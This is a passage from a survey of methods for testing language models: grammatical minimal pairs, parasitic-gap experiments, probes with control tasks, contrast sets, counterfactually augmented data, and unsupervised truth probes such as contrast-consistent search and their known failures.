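If both strings in a pair depend on the same message, their log-probabilities should be correlated across pairs. Hu and colleagues tested this on BLiMP and other collections in English and Chinese, with two models for each language. The correlation was strong, and it generally weakened as the two sentences became less alike in meaning. This rules out the idea that models give all ungrammatical strings the same negligible probability. But the correlation is weak evidence of grammatical knowledge, because the sentences in a pair share most of their words. A model that knew only how common each word is would show a similar correlation.

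The theory also predicts that the gap between the two log-probabilities should correlate with the gap between people's ratings of the sentences. To test this, Hu and colleagues used 1,883 English pairs from articles in a linguistics journal and 213 Chinese pairs from a textbook. People had rated each sentence separately on a seven-point scale. Some of the published pairs had little in common (one matched a sentence about bruised apples with one about a submarine), so the researchers dropped the quarter with the largest differences in wording. The two gaps were correlated in both languages. The correlation weakened as the sentences' meanings diverged in English, but not clearly in Chinese. This agreement with human ratings is harder to explain by word frequency alone.

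The last prediction is that probability should separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly when the pairs are broken up and all the sentences pooled, because differences between messages affect probability much more than a mistake does. Hu and colleagues measured separation as the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one. They tried raw probability and four scores that correct it for length, word frequency or both. None exceeded 0.75, although the same models passed about 80% of the minimal pairs.

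### Who decides that the messages match

The theory answers part of the circularity objection by explaining why the tester must hold the message fixed, where earlier work mostly relied on intuition. But to apply it, linguists still have to judge which rules determine *g*, and someone has to judge whether the two messages match.

For the second judgement, Hu and colleagues used another network, which gives sentences with similar meanings similar vectors. They acknowledge that this is an approximation. Ideally they would compare the message of the grammatical string nearest to each faulty one, but that string is hard to identify across a whole collection. The second network may also respond to the mistake itself, so its measure of similarity in meaning may partly reflect the difference in grammaticality.

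How much these judgements matter depends on the question. If a developer wants to know whether a model's probabilities reflect English agreement, the linguists' rules are the standard the model has to meet, and using them is no more circular than marking an exam with an answer key. The circularity objection applies when a researcher claims that the model itself sorts sentences into grammatical and ungrammatical ones. The equation describes how people produce text, and Hu and colleagues expect their predictions to hold for any model that has learned the resulting probabilities reasonably well. Such a model would give the grammatical sentence the higher probability in most pairs, whether or not any part of it corresponds to *g*.

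Roni Katzir, a linguist who co-wrote the paper with the "splat" example, claimed in 2023, in a passage quoted by Hu and colleagues, that the distinction between likelihood and grammaticality is "entirely foreign" to language models. Evelina Leivada and colleagues object to the pairs themselves. They argue that people can judge a sentence without seeing another version of it, so a model that needs the comparison already differs from them. They also argue that if probability reflected grammar, grammatical sentences should fall above some probability threshold and ungrammatical ones below it.

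No probability threshold can separate grammatical strings from ungrammatical ones, however good a language model's grammar is. The probabilities of all strings add up to 1, so only finitely many strings can be more probable than a given ungrammatical one. Grammatical sentences can be any length, so there are infinitely many of them, and nearly all must be less probable than that ungrammatical string. Hu and colleagues add that a test should suit its subject, and that nobody would judge a squirrel's intelligence by whether it can solve a Rubik's cube. They also reject asking the model whether a sentence is grammatical, because a model that had never come across the word "grammatical" could not answer, however well it had learned the rules.

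This refutes the argument from the missing threshold, since a model that had learned grammar would lack one too, but it does not resolve Katzir's doubt. In a minimal pair, the tester separates grammar from message by keeping the message constant. Someone who recognises that "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" (Noam Chomsky's example from 1957) is grammatical but meaningless separates the two without help. A higher probability for one of two matched sentences does not show that the model can do the same.

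### Faults that appear only in the test

A system's preference between two given sentences may also differ from what it would write. Vamvas and Sennrich (2021) showed this in *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation* by testing English–German translation systems for faults they had no reason to expect. In one set of pairs, the wrong version replaced a noun with the vague "Ding" ("thing"), so that the Prague stock market fell "towards thing" instead of towards the close of trading. Another set used the genitive case after prepositions that require the dative, a mistake people make when they try too hard to be correct. Both faults are very rare in the systems' actual translations.

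On the pairs, however, small systems trained to imitate larger ones scored the version with "Ding" higher in 5.3% of cases and the wrong genitive higher in 8.8%. Vamvas and Sennrich call these results false positives, because the systems do not show these faults when they translate. Their main explanation is that human translators wrote the correct versions, whereas the small systems had learned only from machine translations. When the pairs came from machine translations instead, the rates fell to 1.3% and 0.4%.

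Translation systems do sometimes drop the German prefix "un-", which reverses the meaning of a word, and this error also became less frequent when the pairs were based on machine translations. The small systems scored the wrong translation higher in 21.7% of pairs based on human translations and 6.1% of those based on machine translations. Part of the drop may be due to easier items, because Vamvas and Sennrich discarded machine translations that they could not check automatically against the human ones.

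Testing a model for an implausible fault gives a baseline, as paraphrasing did for the medical questions. If a model fails 5% of the pairs for a fault it never commits, a 6% failure rate for another fault is little evidence that it has that fault. BLiMP has no such baseline, and some failures on it may reflect unfamiliar sentences more than missing rules.

### Parasitic gaps

The choice of baseline matters most in a dispute over whether children are born with some knowledge of grammar. According to the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, children come to know rules that a learner without inborn biases could not learn from the speech around them. Language models offer a rough test because nobody builds the rules of grammar into them. If a model learns a rule from a realistic amount of text, a child might also learn it from experience.

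The rule concerns fillers and gaps. In "I know who you talked with yesterday", "who" is the filler, and the gap comes after "with", where a person's name would normally go. The sentence becomes ungrammatical if a name fills the gap ("I know who you talked with Mary yesterday") or if "that" replaces "who" while the gap stays open. In *Using Computational Models to Test Syntactic Learnability*, Wilcox, Futrell and Levy (2021) tested combinations of these features and found that models had learned the dependency, along with constraints on where gaps can occur. They took this as evidence against the poverty of the stimulus argument for this structure.

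Lan and colleagues replied with a harder case. Some phrases, called islands, normally cannot contain a gap, but a second gap elsewhere in the sentence can make one acceptable. The gap in the island is then called parasitic. "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy soon" has a gap after "to" and another after "annoy", and means that John's talking to a certain person will soon annoy that person. If "you" fills the second gap, the sentence becomes ungrammatical. A model that has learned the rule should therefore give "soon" a higher probability than "you" after "annoy". All seven models that Lan and colleagues tested gave "you" the higher probability, including some trained on more text than a person could hear in many lifetimes.

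Researchers measure surprise as surprisal, the negative base-2 logarithm of a word's probability, so each extra bit halves the probability. *Exploring Gaps in the APS* (Pistotti, Brown and Witbrock, 2025) includes an item that shows the problem with the comparison. After "I know who Bob's talking to is about to bother", GPT-2 gives "you" a surprisal of 4.14 bits and "soon" 22.98. But "you" is also far less surprising than "soon" when the sentence has no filler, at 5.77 bits against 23.34, so a model could know the rule and still prefer "you". Across the collection, the adverbs were about 11.5 bits more surprising than the words that filled the gap, which makes them roughly 2,900 times less probable.

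A difference of differences removes this advantage. Lan and colleagues compare how much the model favours the gap after "who" with how much it favours the gap after "that":

D = [S(you | who) − S(soon | who)] − [S(you | that) − S(soon | that)]

S is surprisal, and a positive D means that "who" makes the gap more expected. For Bob's sentence, D = (4.14 − 22.98) − (5.77 − 23.34) = −1.27 bits. GPT-2 still fails, but by about 1 bit instead of almost 19.

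Pistotti and colleagues prefer what they describe as Wilcox's method, which keeps the measured word the same and changes only "who" to "that". They consider it easier to interpret. The two methods are closer than this suggests, and Lan and colleagues say they took the sentences without a filler from Wilcox's own procedure. Rearranging the formula gives

D = [S(you | who) − S(you | that)] − [S(soon | who) − S(soon | that)]

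which is one direct comparison minus another. For Bob's sentence these are −1.63 and −0.36, and the result is again −1.27. Reporting the two parts separately shows where a model goes wrong, but it does not add a new measurement.

GPT-2's results depend heavily on both the measure and the test sentences. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Evaluating The Impact of Stimulus Quality in Investigations of LLM Language Performance* (2025), the same three researchers point out that "John's talking to" can also be read as "John is talking to", which has a different structure. They removed the ambiguous items and later wrote new ones with phrases such as "the story about". The percentages below are the share of items that GPT-2 passed.

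| Sentences | Prefers the gap after "who" | Favours the gap more after "who" than after "that" |
|---|---|---|
| Lan and colleagues' original 8,064 items | 5.6% | 68.8% |
| The 5,760 left after removing "John's talking to" and similar phrases | 7.0% | 72.9% |
| 10 new items | 60.0% | 80.0% |
| 33 new items from the later experiment | 51.5% | 87.9% |

Removing the ambiguity barely changed the results. They improved much more with the new sentences, which also replaced words like "you" with names or noun phrases. These are less common, so the gap is no longer compared with one of the most frequent words in English. GPT-2 may therefore have improved on the direct preference for reasons unrelated to parasitic gaps. The difference of differences should be less sensitive to word frequency, so its rise from 68.8% to 87.9% is better evidence that GPT-2 had learned more than the original sentences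 showed.

Pistotti and colleagues then changed "who" to "that" in all four arrangements of the two gaps. "Who" made the word after an open second gap less surprising, by 2.61 bits when the first gap was also open and by 3.50 bits when it was filled. It made a noun phrase in the second gap more surprising, by 1.32 and 4.22 bits respectively. All four effects were statistically significant, and they conclude that GPT-2 has robust knowledge of how fillers license gaps, even in these complex sentences.

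That conclusion is weaker than it may sound, because a model that ignored the first gap and had learned only that "who" calls for a gap somewhere would also produce all four effects. The first gap is parasitic because it needs the second one. With the first gap held constant, the difference of differences computed from these four effects is 3.93 bits when that gap is open and 7.72 bits when it is filled. So an earlier gap roughly halves the effect of "who", as if GPT-2 sometimes treated the filler as already used. But the sentences with "that" and an open first gap are already ungrammatical before the second gap, which makes them a doubtful baseline. The results support the claim that GPT-2 has learned to predict gaps after fillers in general, but they don't show whether it has learned the rule for parasitic gaps.

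One of Lan and colleagues' results does not depend on the choice between these measures. When they retrained one of their models on text with added examples of parasitic gaps and a related construction, its performance improved considerably. They tentatively conclude that the original failure was at least partly due to a lack of examples in the text. Larger models may have seen enough examples. According to *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models* (2025), GPT-4 judges English parasitic gaps almost perfectly. But it was trained on far more language than any child hears, so its success does little to settle the argument about children.

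### Probes for grammar

Researchers also look for grammatical categories in a model's activations. They typically train a probe to predict from the activations whether each word is a noun, a verb or some other part of speech. High accuracy does not necessarily mean that the activations encode these categories, because the probe may have learned them during its own training. If the activations only identify each word, a powerful probe can still memorise that "dog" is usually a noun and "bark" usually a verb.

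John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a baseline for probe accuracy in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). In a control task, every word gets a random label and keeps it wherever it appears, so "dog" might always be category 7. The labels follow no rule of language, so a probe can predict them only by memorising words. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that scores 97% on parts of speech and 92% on random labels has a selectivity of 5 points, while one that scores 96% and 70% has a selectivity of 26. The second probe is slightly less accurate on parts of speech but gives better evidence that they were already in the activations.

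"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" found that popular probes were not selective when applied to ELMo, a language model from 2018. The choice of measure also affected which layer seemed to encode grammar. Probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer but much more selective on its second. Researchers have since adapted the control-task baseline to probes for evaluation awareness.

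Tiago Pimentel and colleagues rejected the preference for simple probes in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020). A network computes its activations from the sentence, so they cannot contain more information about its grammar than the sentence does. This can be written as I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S), where T is the grammatical property, R the activations, S the sentence and I the information that one carries about the other. If the activations preserve the whole sentence, the two sides are equal, and the network "encodes" every grammatical property that the words reveal. On this view, a probe estimates information, and a weak probe only gives a worse estimate. Pimentel and colleagues therefore recommend using the best probe available and comparing the result with what the same method gets from a simpler representation, such as a fixed vector for each word.

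The two papers are about different properties. Pimentel and colleagues are right that the presence of information is an easy test to pass, since a copy of the sentence would pass it. Hewitt and Liang's measure concerns how easily a probe can extract the information, which may be closer to what people mean when they call a category part of the network. But that ease depends on the kind of probe the researcher chooses. A category that a simple probe cannot find may still be easy for the rest of the network to use.

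In minimal-pair probing, the researcher trains a probe to distinguish the grammatical sentence in each pair from the ungrammatical one, then tests it on pairs it has not seen. If the pairs include "The dog is barking" and "The dog are barking", and also "The dogs are barking" and "The dogs is barking", each noun and verb appears equally often in grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The probe therefore can't succeed by memorising labels for single words and needs information about how the words combine. Linyang He and colleagues (2024) applied the method to BLiMP in *Decoding Probing* and found that the first third of GPT-2's layers already carried robust information about whether a sentence was grammatical.

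Even when the two sentences in a pair have matched words, the ungrammatical one is usually less probable, so a probe may be detecting only that GPT-2 assigned a word low probability. To separate grammaticality from probability, researchers need grammatical sentences that are improbable and ungrammatical ones that are probable, such as "The moons emerge" and "The moon emerge", since GPT-2 assigns the ungrammatical string a higher probability. A probe that still classified such strings correctly would be detecting something other than probability. To find out whether the model uses that information, researchers would have to alter the activations, as they have done for agreement.

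## Edited test items as a test of reading and sentiment judgement

Researchers generated new sentences for grammar benchmarks such as BLiMP. To test reading comprehension, or the ability to tell a favourable film review from an unfavourable one, they can instead edit items from an existing test. Editing helps because models can use shortcuts to score well on ordinary tests. Researchers usually split one large batch of items at random into a training set and a test set, so any habit of the people who wrote the items turns up in both. In SNLI, for example, a model has to decide whether the first sentence of a pair implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The words "cat" and "sleeping" almost never appear in pairs where the answer is "implies", so a model can improve its score by learning to rule out that answer whenever a cat appears.

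Gardner and colleagues designed contrast sets to expose such shortcuts. An edit changes the right answer but leaves the test writers' habits in place, so a model that relies on those habits will tend to repeat its old answer. Gardner and colleagues recommend that a test's builders also write the edits, because they know which abilities it should measure. The editors should not look at a model's answers while they work, since the set would then reflect that model's quirks.

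### An edited film review

One of their sets starts from a negative IMDb film review. The reviewer had high hopes for the film despite a bad review in the paper, was "extremely tolerant", sat through all of it and felt "quite sick by the end". The editors made the review positive by changing only "tolerant" to "amused" and "sick" to "happy".

A model that calls every review negative, or every review that contains "bad", gets the original right and the edited version wrong, so it fails the set. But a model that calls a review positive only if it contains "happy" gets both versions right, as does a model that reads the review the way a person would, so the set doesn't distinguish between them.

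### Scores on ten datasets

Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets and tested one model on each. In the table, consistency is the percentage of sets in which the model got every item right, including the original. The datasets use different scoring rules, so the rows are not directly comparable.

| Dataset | Task | Original items | Edited items | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
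| NLVR2 | Is a sentence true of two photographs? | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| IMDb | Is a film review positive or negative? | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| MATRES | Which of two events came first? | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| UD English | Which word does a phrase belong to? | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |
| PERSPECTRUM | Is an argument for or against a claim? | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| DROP | Questions that need counting or arithmetic | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
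| Quoref | Questions about whom a text refers to | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| ROPES | Applying a cause and effect to a new case | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
| BoolQ | Yes/no questions about a paragraph | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| MC-TACO | How long or how often things happen | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

The models, which include BERT and RoBERTa, were at or near the best available in 2020 but are far smaller than current chatbots. The researchers trained each one on the dataset's own training items.

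The edited items might have been harder than the originals. To check, the researchers took four of the tests themselves, and nobody answered items they had written. On film reviews they scored 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the edited versions, while BERT fell from 93.8% to 84.2%. On Quoref, however, the researchers' score fell by 6.8 points and the model's fell by 15.1, so harder or faulty items may explain a good part of the model's drop.

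Several studies of newer models use edits that leave the right answer unchanged. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that most models vary their answers when researchers reword the questions, and that even the steadiest models are not perfectly consistent. In *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026), rewriting the logical operators in reasoning problems barely changed the accuracy of Gemma 27B and Qwen 4B. Some answers switched from right to wrong, but about as many switched from wrong to right.

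Rewording an item tests whether a model is too sensitive to wording, but not whether it misses changes in meaning, which is what a contrast set tests. A model that gave the same answer to everything would be consistent under rewording but would fail every contrast set whose items have different answers. The newer results therefore don't show whether current models have overcome the weakness that Gardner and colleagues found.

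*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) describes a test in which a model edits a multiple-choice question and then answers the edited version. This partly avoids the circularity objection because the edit comes from the model rather than the tester. But a model's edits and answers can be consistent with each other even when they rely on a category that no person would recognise, so the test measures self-consistency more than reading ability.

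### What a low consistency score means

Consistency depends heavily on accuracy. *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (Johnson and Marasović, 2023) works out the limits for pairs of items. If a model answers *a* of the 2*n* items in *n* pairs correctly, the number of pairs it gets entirely right must be between *a* − *n* (or zero, if that is negative) and *a*/2, rounded down. A model that gets 130 of 200 items right can therefore have a consistency anywhere from 30% to 65%.

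If a model's correct answers were distributed among the items at random, about *p*² of the pairs would be entirely correct, where *p* is the model's accuracy. *Relative consistency* is the probability that such a random arrangement produces a consistency no higher than the model's.

The models for UD English and ROPES had almost the same consistency, 17.3% and 17.6%, but their accuracy differed. Averaged over original and edited items, the UD English model's accuracy was 55.3%. Chance would then give about 31% of pairs entirely correct, well above the model's actual consistency, and its relative consistency is close to zero. The ROPES model's accuracy was 40.1%, so chance would give about 16%, slightly below its actual consistency, and its relative consistency is 97.8%.

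The UD English model is a parser, a program that works out the structure of a sentence. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase beginning with "with" belongs to "talks", but if the sentence ends "with great urgency", the phrase belongs to "demanded". A parser that always chose "talks" would get exactly one sentence right in every such pair, giving it 50% accuracy and zero consistency. Gardner and colleagues conclude that their parser behaved much like this, attaching the phrase to the word that usually goes with "with" and almost never responding to the rest of the phrase. Relative consistency supports that explanation, since the parser got both sentences right much less often than expected by chance.

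A result above chance is harder to interpret. Johnson and Marasović assume that all items are equally difficult, which they acknowledge is false. If some passages are easy and others hard, a model will tend to get both items in a pair right or both wrong, so its consistency will exceed *p*² even if it has no special grasp of the difference between the two items.

### Training on edited reviews

Edited items can also serve as training data. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to rewrite film reviews to reverse their verdicts. The workers had to keep each review coherent and make no unnecessary changes. Researchers call the combined set of originals and rewrites counterfactually augmented data.

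After training on 3,400 ordinary reviews, a simple classifier that gives each word a weight scored 85.1% on ordinary reviews but only 54.3% on edited ones, where guessing would give 50%. When half of its training reviews were edited versions of the other half, it scored 83.7% on ordinary reviews and 87.3% on edited ones. The same change in training data raised BERT's accuracy on Amazon product reviews from 80.0% to 85.1%.

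Kaushik and colleagues attribute the improvement to the words that editors leave unchanged. Classifiers trained on only one kind of review had associated "romantic" with good reviews and "horror" with bad ones. The editors had no reason to change either word, so in the combined data each appears in both good and bad reviews and no longer predicts the verdict.

Models can also learn to ignore genuine cues in the same way. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, give the example of a lady whose two children are eating a pizza, which implies that two children are eating something. An editor can make the second statement false by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If editors always change the verb, the number appears equally often in true and false statements, so a model learns to ignore it.

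Joshi and He trained RoBERTa on SNLI items that editors had changed by inserting words. It scored 79.3% on other items of that kind but only 55.0% on items where the edit changed a negation. Training on the same number of ordinary items gave 69.3% on the negation edits. They also analysed a simplified linear model in which genuine and misleading cues are equally strong overall. In that model, training on edits does more harm than good if the edited cues make up less than about 77% of the total strength of the genuine ones.

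As Joshi and He added more kinds of edit while keeping the number of training items constant, RoBERTa did better on a different dataset. They also cite evidence that editors find passages that matter. *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2020) found that adding noise to the edited passages hurt performance more than adding it elsewhere.

### The habits of editors

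Editors introduce patterns of their own. When Kaushik's workers made a review positive, the words they inserted most often included "great", "good" and "best", and most of their edits fell into a few common types, such as changing a star rating or hinting at sarcasm. BERT learned to distinguish edited reviews from originals with 77.3% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

In SNLI, a second sentence that contains "not" or "no" usually contradicts the first, which gives models a shortcut. Joshi and He found that adding edited items made this pattern stronger. Models trained on the edited items scored 49.6% on a test where negation words are misleading, compared with 57.5% for models trained on ordinary items.

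Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, looked for the same fault in the 2020 contrast sets. Many single words in BoolQ's questions predicted the answer before editing, but almost none did afterwards. In the IMDb reviews, single words predicted the verdict about as well after editing as before. The researchers propose that the results differ because of how often an edit changed the right answer, which was always in IMDb but 43% of the time for the median word in BoolQ.

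They prove, under assumptions they call very strong, that edits remove single-word cues if half of them change the answer. If editors insert "amazing" only to turn bad reviews into good ones, the word still predicts a good review. Editors can weaken this link by also adding "an amazing waste of money" to a review that stays negative. A good contrast set therefore also needs edits that leave the answer unchanged, which makes it more like a crossed design.

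*Competency Problems* also claims more broadly that in a test of language understanding, every link between a single word and the right answer is spurious. A competent reader knows that "amazing" can appear in a bad review. But someone who only wants to sort film reviews can reasonably use the word as evidence. Whether "amazing" is a confound therefore depends on what the tester wants to measure.

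The choice of editor affects the score too. Gardner's group of experts edited the same 488 test reviews as the crowd workers. Their BERT model lost 9.6 points of accuracy on the experts' edits, while a similar BERT model trained on 19,000 ordinary reviews lost only 4.9 points on the crowd workers' edits. *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (2024) found that classifiers often did better on edits by the language model GPT-4o than on the original items, and suggested that those edits may be too easy to be useful.

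### Success and failure as evidence

Suppose a researcher claims that a model applies the editors' distinction between positive and negative reviews throughout a contrast set. One wrong answer refutes this claim if the editors' label is right. If every answer is right, the claim is true of that set, but so is the same claim about any other rule that agrees with the editors on those items, such as looking for the word "happy". The rule-counting example showed how many such rules can remain.

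Success can still be informative, because each new item can eliminate rival explanations for it. An editor who suspects that a model labels any review containing "happy" as positive can add a negative review that says, "I would have been happy to leave after ten minutes." If the model labels it negative, that eliminates the suspected rule. However, as with a crossed design, editors can deliberately eliminate only the rules they think of.

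A model may understand a passage and still be marked wrong, because the label itself may be doubtful. An item in MC-TACO describes a man as a dissolute alcoholic and counts "every other night" as a likely answer to how often he drinks. The edited version gives him "very healthy habits", which should make that answer unlikely. But a reader could reasonably think that an alcoholic drinks every night, or that a healthy man drinks every other night.

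Human error rates show how many failures to expect from doubtful labels and ordinary slips. The researchers got 5.7% of the original film reviews and 6.1% of the edited ones wrong. A reader with the same error rates would fail about 12% of the sets if no set contained both kinds of mistake, and fewer otherwise. BERT failed 22%. Doubtful labels and slips could explain any one of its failures but probably not the whole difference, although the human figures come from a smaller sample.

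BERT distinguished good reviews from bad ones less reliably than people did, but its errors do not by themselves show that it cannot make the distinction. The researchers can make it, and they still had a 6% error rate.

Failures are more informative when they match what a particular shortcut would produce. Questions in DROP about the order of events usually mention them in the same order as the passage, so a model could do well without working out what happened when. In a sample of 100 edited items, the model scored 67.5 on those where the editors had added a step of reasoning and 47.3 on those where they had reordered events. Only 25 of the items had reordered events, but we would expect a model that relied on the order of mention to score low on them.

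## Statement pairs as a test of whether a model represents truth

Contrast sets compare a model's answers with labels that people wrote. But a model may give a false answer even when its activations contain enough information for the right one, for instance because it is imitating people who repeat a misconception. Researchers therefore want to learn from the activations which statements a model treats as true, whatever it outputs.

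In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to do this without using true/false labels to train the probe. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), has four steps.

1. Write each yes/no question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". For "Are cats mammals?", the "Yes" version is true and the "No" version is false, but the method never receives this information.
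2. Run both versions through the model and record the activations at the end of each.
3. Subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". Otherwise the clearest difference within each pair would be the final word.
4. Train a probe to turn the activations into a number between 0 and 1, which stands for the probability that the text is true. Call this number p⁺ for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version.

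Training minimises the sum of two losses, averaged over all the questions:

L(consistency) = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

L(confidence) = [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could achieve this by always answering one half, so the confidence loss pushes one of the two numbers towards zero. Here are four possible outputs for the question about cats:

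| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

The last row has the lowest loss, although it implies that cats are not mammals. A probe that gets every question wrong can have as low a loss as one that gets every question right, so Burns and colleagues scored each probe using whichever reading of its output gave the higher accuracy.

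Averaged over ten datasets and five models, CCS was 71.2% accurate. The models' own answers were 67.2% accurate, after a correction that made the two possible answers equally common, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions before the prompt. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. Correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the models, so the unusual prompt, rather than the false answers in it, may have caused the drop. That possibility weakens the evidence that CCS recovers what a model "knows" when its output is false.

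### Any yes/no feature achieves the best loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that every yes/no feature of the questions is consistent in this way, whereas Burns and colleagues had expected few features other than truth to be. Let *h* be any such feature, for example whether a question mentions an animal, with *h*(*q*) = 1 if question *q* has the feature and 0 if it doesn't.

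1. Choose a probe that outputs p⁺ = *h*(*q*) and p⁻ = 1 − *h*(*q*).
2. Its consistency loss is [*h*(*q*) − (1 − (1 − *h*(*q*)))]² = [*h*(*q*) − *h*(*q*)]² = 0.
3. One of *h*(*q*) and 1 − *h*(*q*) is always 0, so the confidence loss is also 0.
4. The total is 0, the lowest possible loss. CCS answers a question with the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which is *h*(*q*).

This probe answers "yes" to exactly the questions that mention an animal, and no probe for truth can have a lower loss. With ten questions, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to assign yes and no, and all of them have zero loss. Adding contrast pairs doesn't rule out any of these ways, whereas each filled cell in the rule-counting example halved the number of surviving rules.

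A second theorem covers probes whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. Wherever a probe's answer differs from the desired feature, replacing its outputs p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ flips the answer without changing the loss. This holds if the confidence loss treats outputs near 0 and near 1 alike, which requires a small correction to the original formula.

The theorems do not show that CCS will find an arbitrary feature. A simple probe may be unable to compute most such features from the activations, and training may favour some over others. If the favoured feature happens to be truth, CCS works, but not because of the consistency requirement.

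### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues tested which features CCS training favours by planting some in the prompts. They gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, film reviews followed by the word "positive" or "negative", and CCS found the correct verdicts with high accuracy. They then added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on the verdicts fell to chance, 50%. Many of the CCS probes now perfectly separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts, while others did not, although the probes differed only in their random starting values. This fault differs from the memorising that control tasks detect, because the activations did carry the planted feature.

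In a more realistic version, the prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies and said, at random, that she thought the review was positive or negative. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. With T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, this happened only after the prompt had repeated her opinion several times. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes may instead have been tracking whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt, which would give the same result.

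That explanation does not work for their next experiment, in which Alice stated no opinion on the item. According to earlier examples in the prompt, she answers wrongly whenever a text is about a company, because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then matched her wrong answers on texts about companies, while still doing relatively well on other topics.

Farquhar and colleagues compared CCS with principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the data vary most, without using consistency. The two methods agreed more often than independent methods with the same accuracy would. Burns and colleagues also found similar performance, with a version of principal component analysis scoring 70.1%, about a point below CCS. Most of CCS's success seems to come from the contrast pairs, which make the difference between right and wrong answers stand out unless some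 other difference is more prominent.

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) showed that CCS can fail without a planted distraction. It tested CCS on Meta's LLaMA 30b, using plain statements and their negations, such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". The probes achieved low losses, but their accuracy was only 50% to 57%. In the model's last layer, the average output was 0.968 for affirmative statements and 0.035 for negated ones, even though only about half of each were true. CCS had learned to detect the word "not", which the subtraction in step 3 should have hidden. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) adds that even a successful subtraction only makes the next feature the most prominent one, and that feature might not be knowledge.

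### What labels bring in

One remedy is to train the probe on labeled statements, which worked well in all of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments. The activations therefore contained the right answers, and the methods without labels merely had no criterion that favored them. But a label records what the tester takes to be true, and the aim was to find out what the *model* takes to be true. Farquhar and colleagues point out that nobody has a well-defined procedure for establishing this without relying on the tester's own judgment of what is true.

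The need for labels also restricts which statements a tester can use. Levinstein and Herrmann observe that people can label "Tripoli is a city in Libya" without dispute, but not "We are morally responsible for our choices". Once the tester removes the disputed statements, nearly all the remaining true ones are also commonly believed, easy to verify online and accepted by scientists. A probe for any of these properties would score about as well as a probe for truth. This is Goodman's constant companionship difficulty, in which one property, such as green, never appears without another, such as black.

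Some of the properties that accompany truth are easy to separate from it. For example, a dataset can separate truth from common belief by including obscure facts and popular myths. But no labelled dataset can separate "true" from "true according to the tester", because the tester supplies the labels. The difference hardly matters for a question like the capital of France, but it matters for questions that people cannot answer, where reading the answer from a model's activations would be most useful.

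Unlabelled statement pairs can't distinguish truth from other properties that vary with it, but labelling them introduces the tester's own judgement. Relying on that judgement is the less serious problem if the tester can at least rule out the other properties that someone has thought of.

### Negation as a crossed design

Tests on negated statements revealed one such companion. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the probes of Azaria and Mitchell (2023), which were trained on labelled statements about topics such as animals, cities and companies. Depending on the layer, the probes classified 81% to 83% of scientific facts correctly, although that topic was not in their training data. On negated versions of such facts they scored only 37% to 41%, worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised this to between 53% and 60%.

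Accuracy well below 50% suggests that the probes had found a feature that correlates with truth in affirmative statements and with falsehood in negated ones. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) suggest that this feature might be "close association", since "Paris" and "France" are closely associated whether or not the sentence contains "not".

Suppose a model's activations have just two coordinates, one for truth (1 or −1) and a stronger one for association (2 or −2). The average-and-subtract method subtracts the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones and uses the result to score statements. A positive score means "true".

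| Statement | Truth | Association | Score if trained on the first two rows | Score if trained on all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | −2 | −10 | −2 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | 2 | 6 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Japan | 1 | −2 | −6 | 2 |

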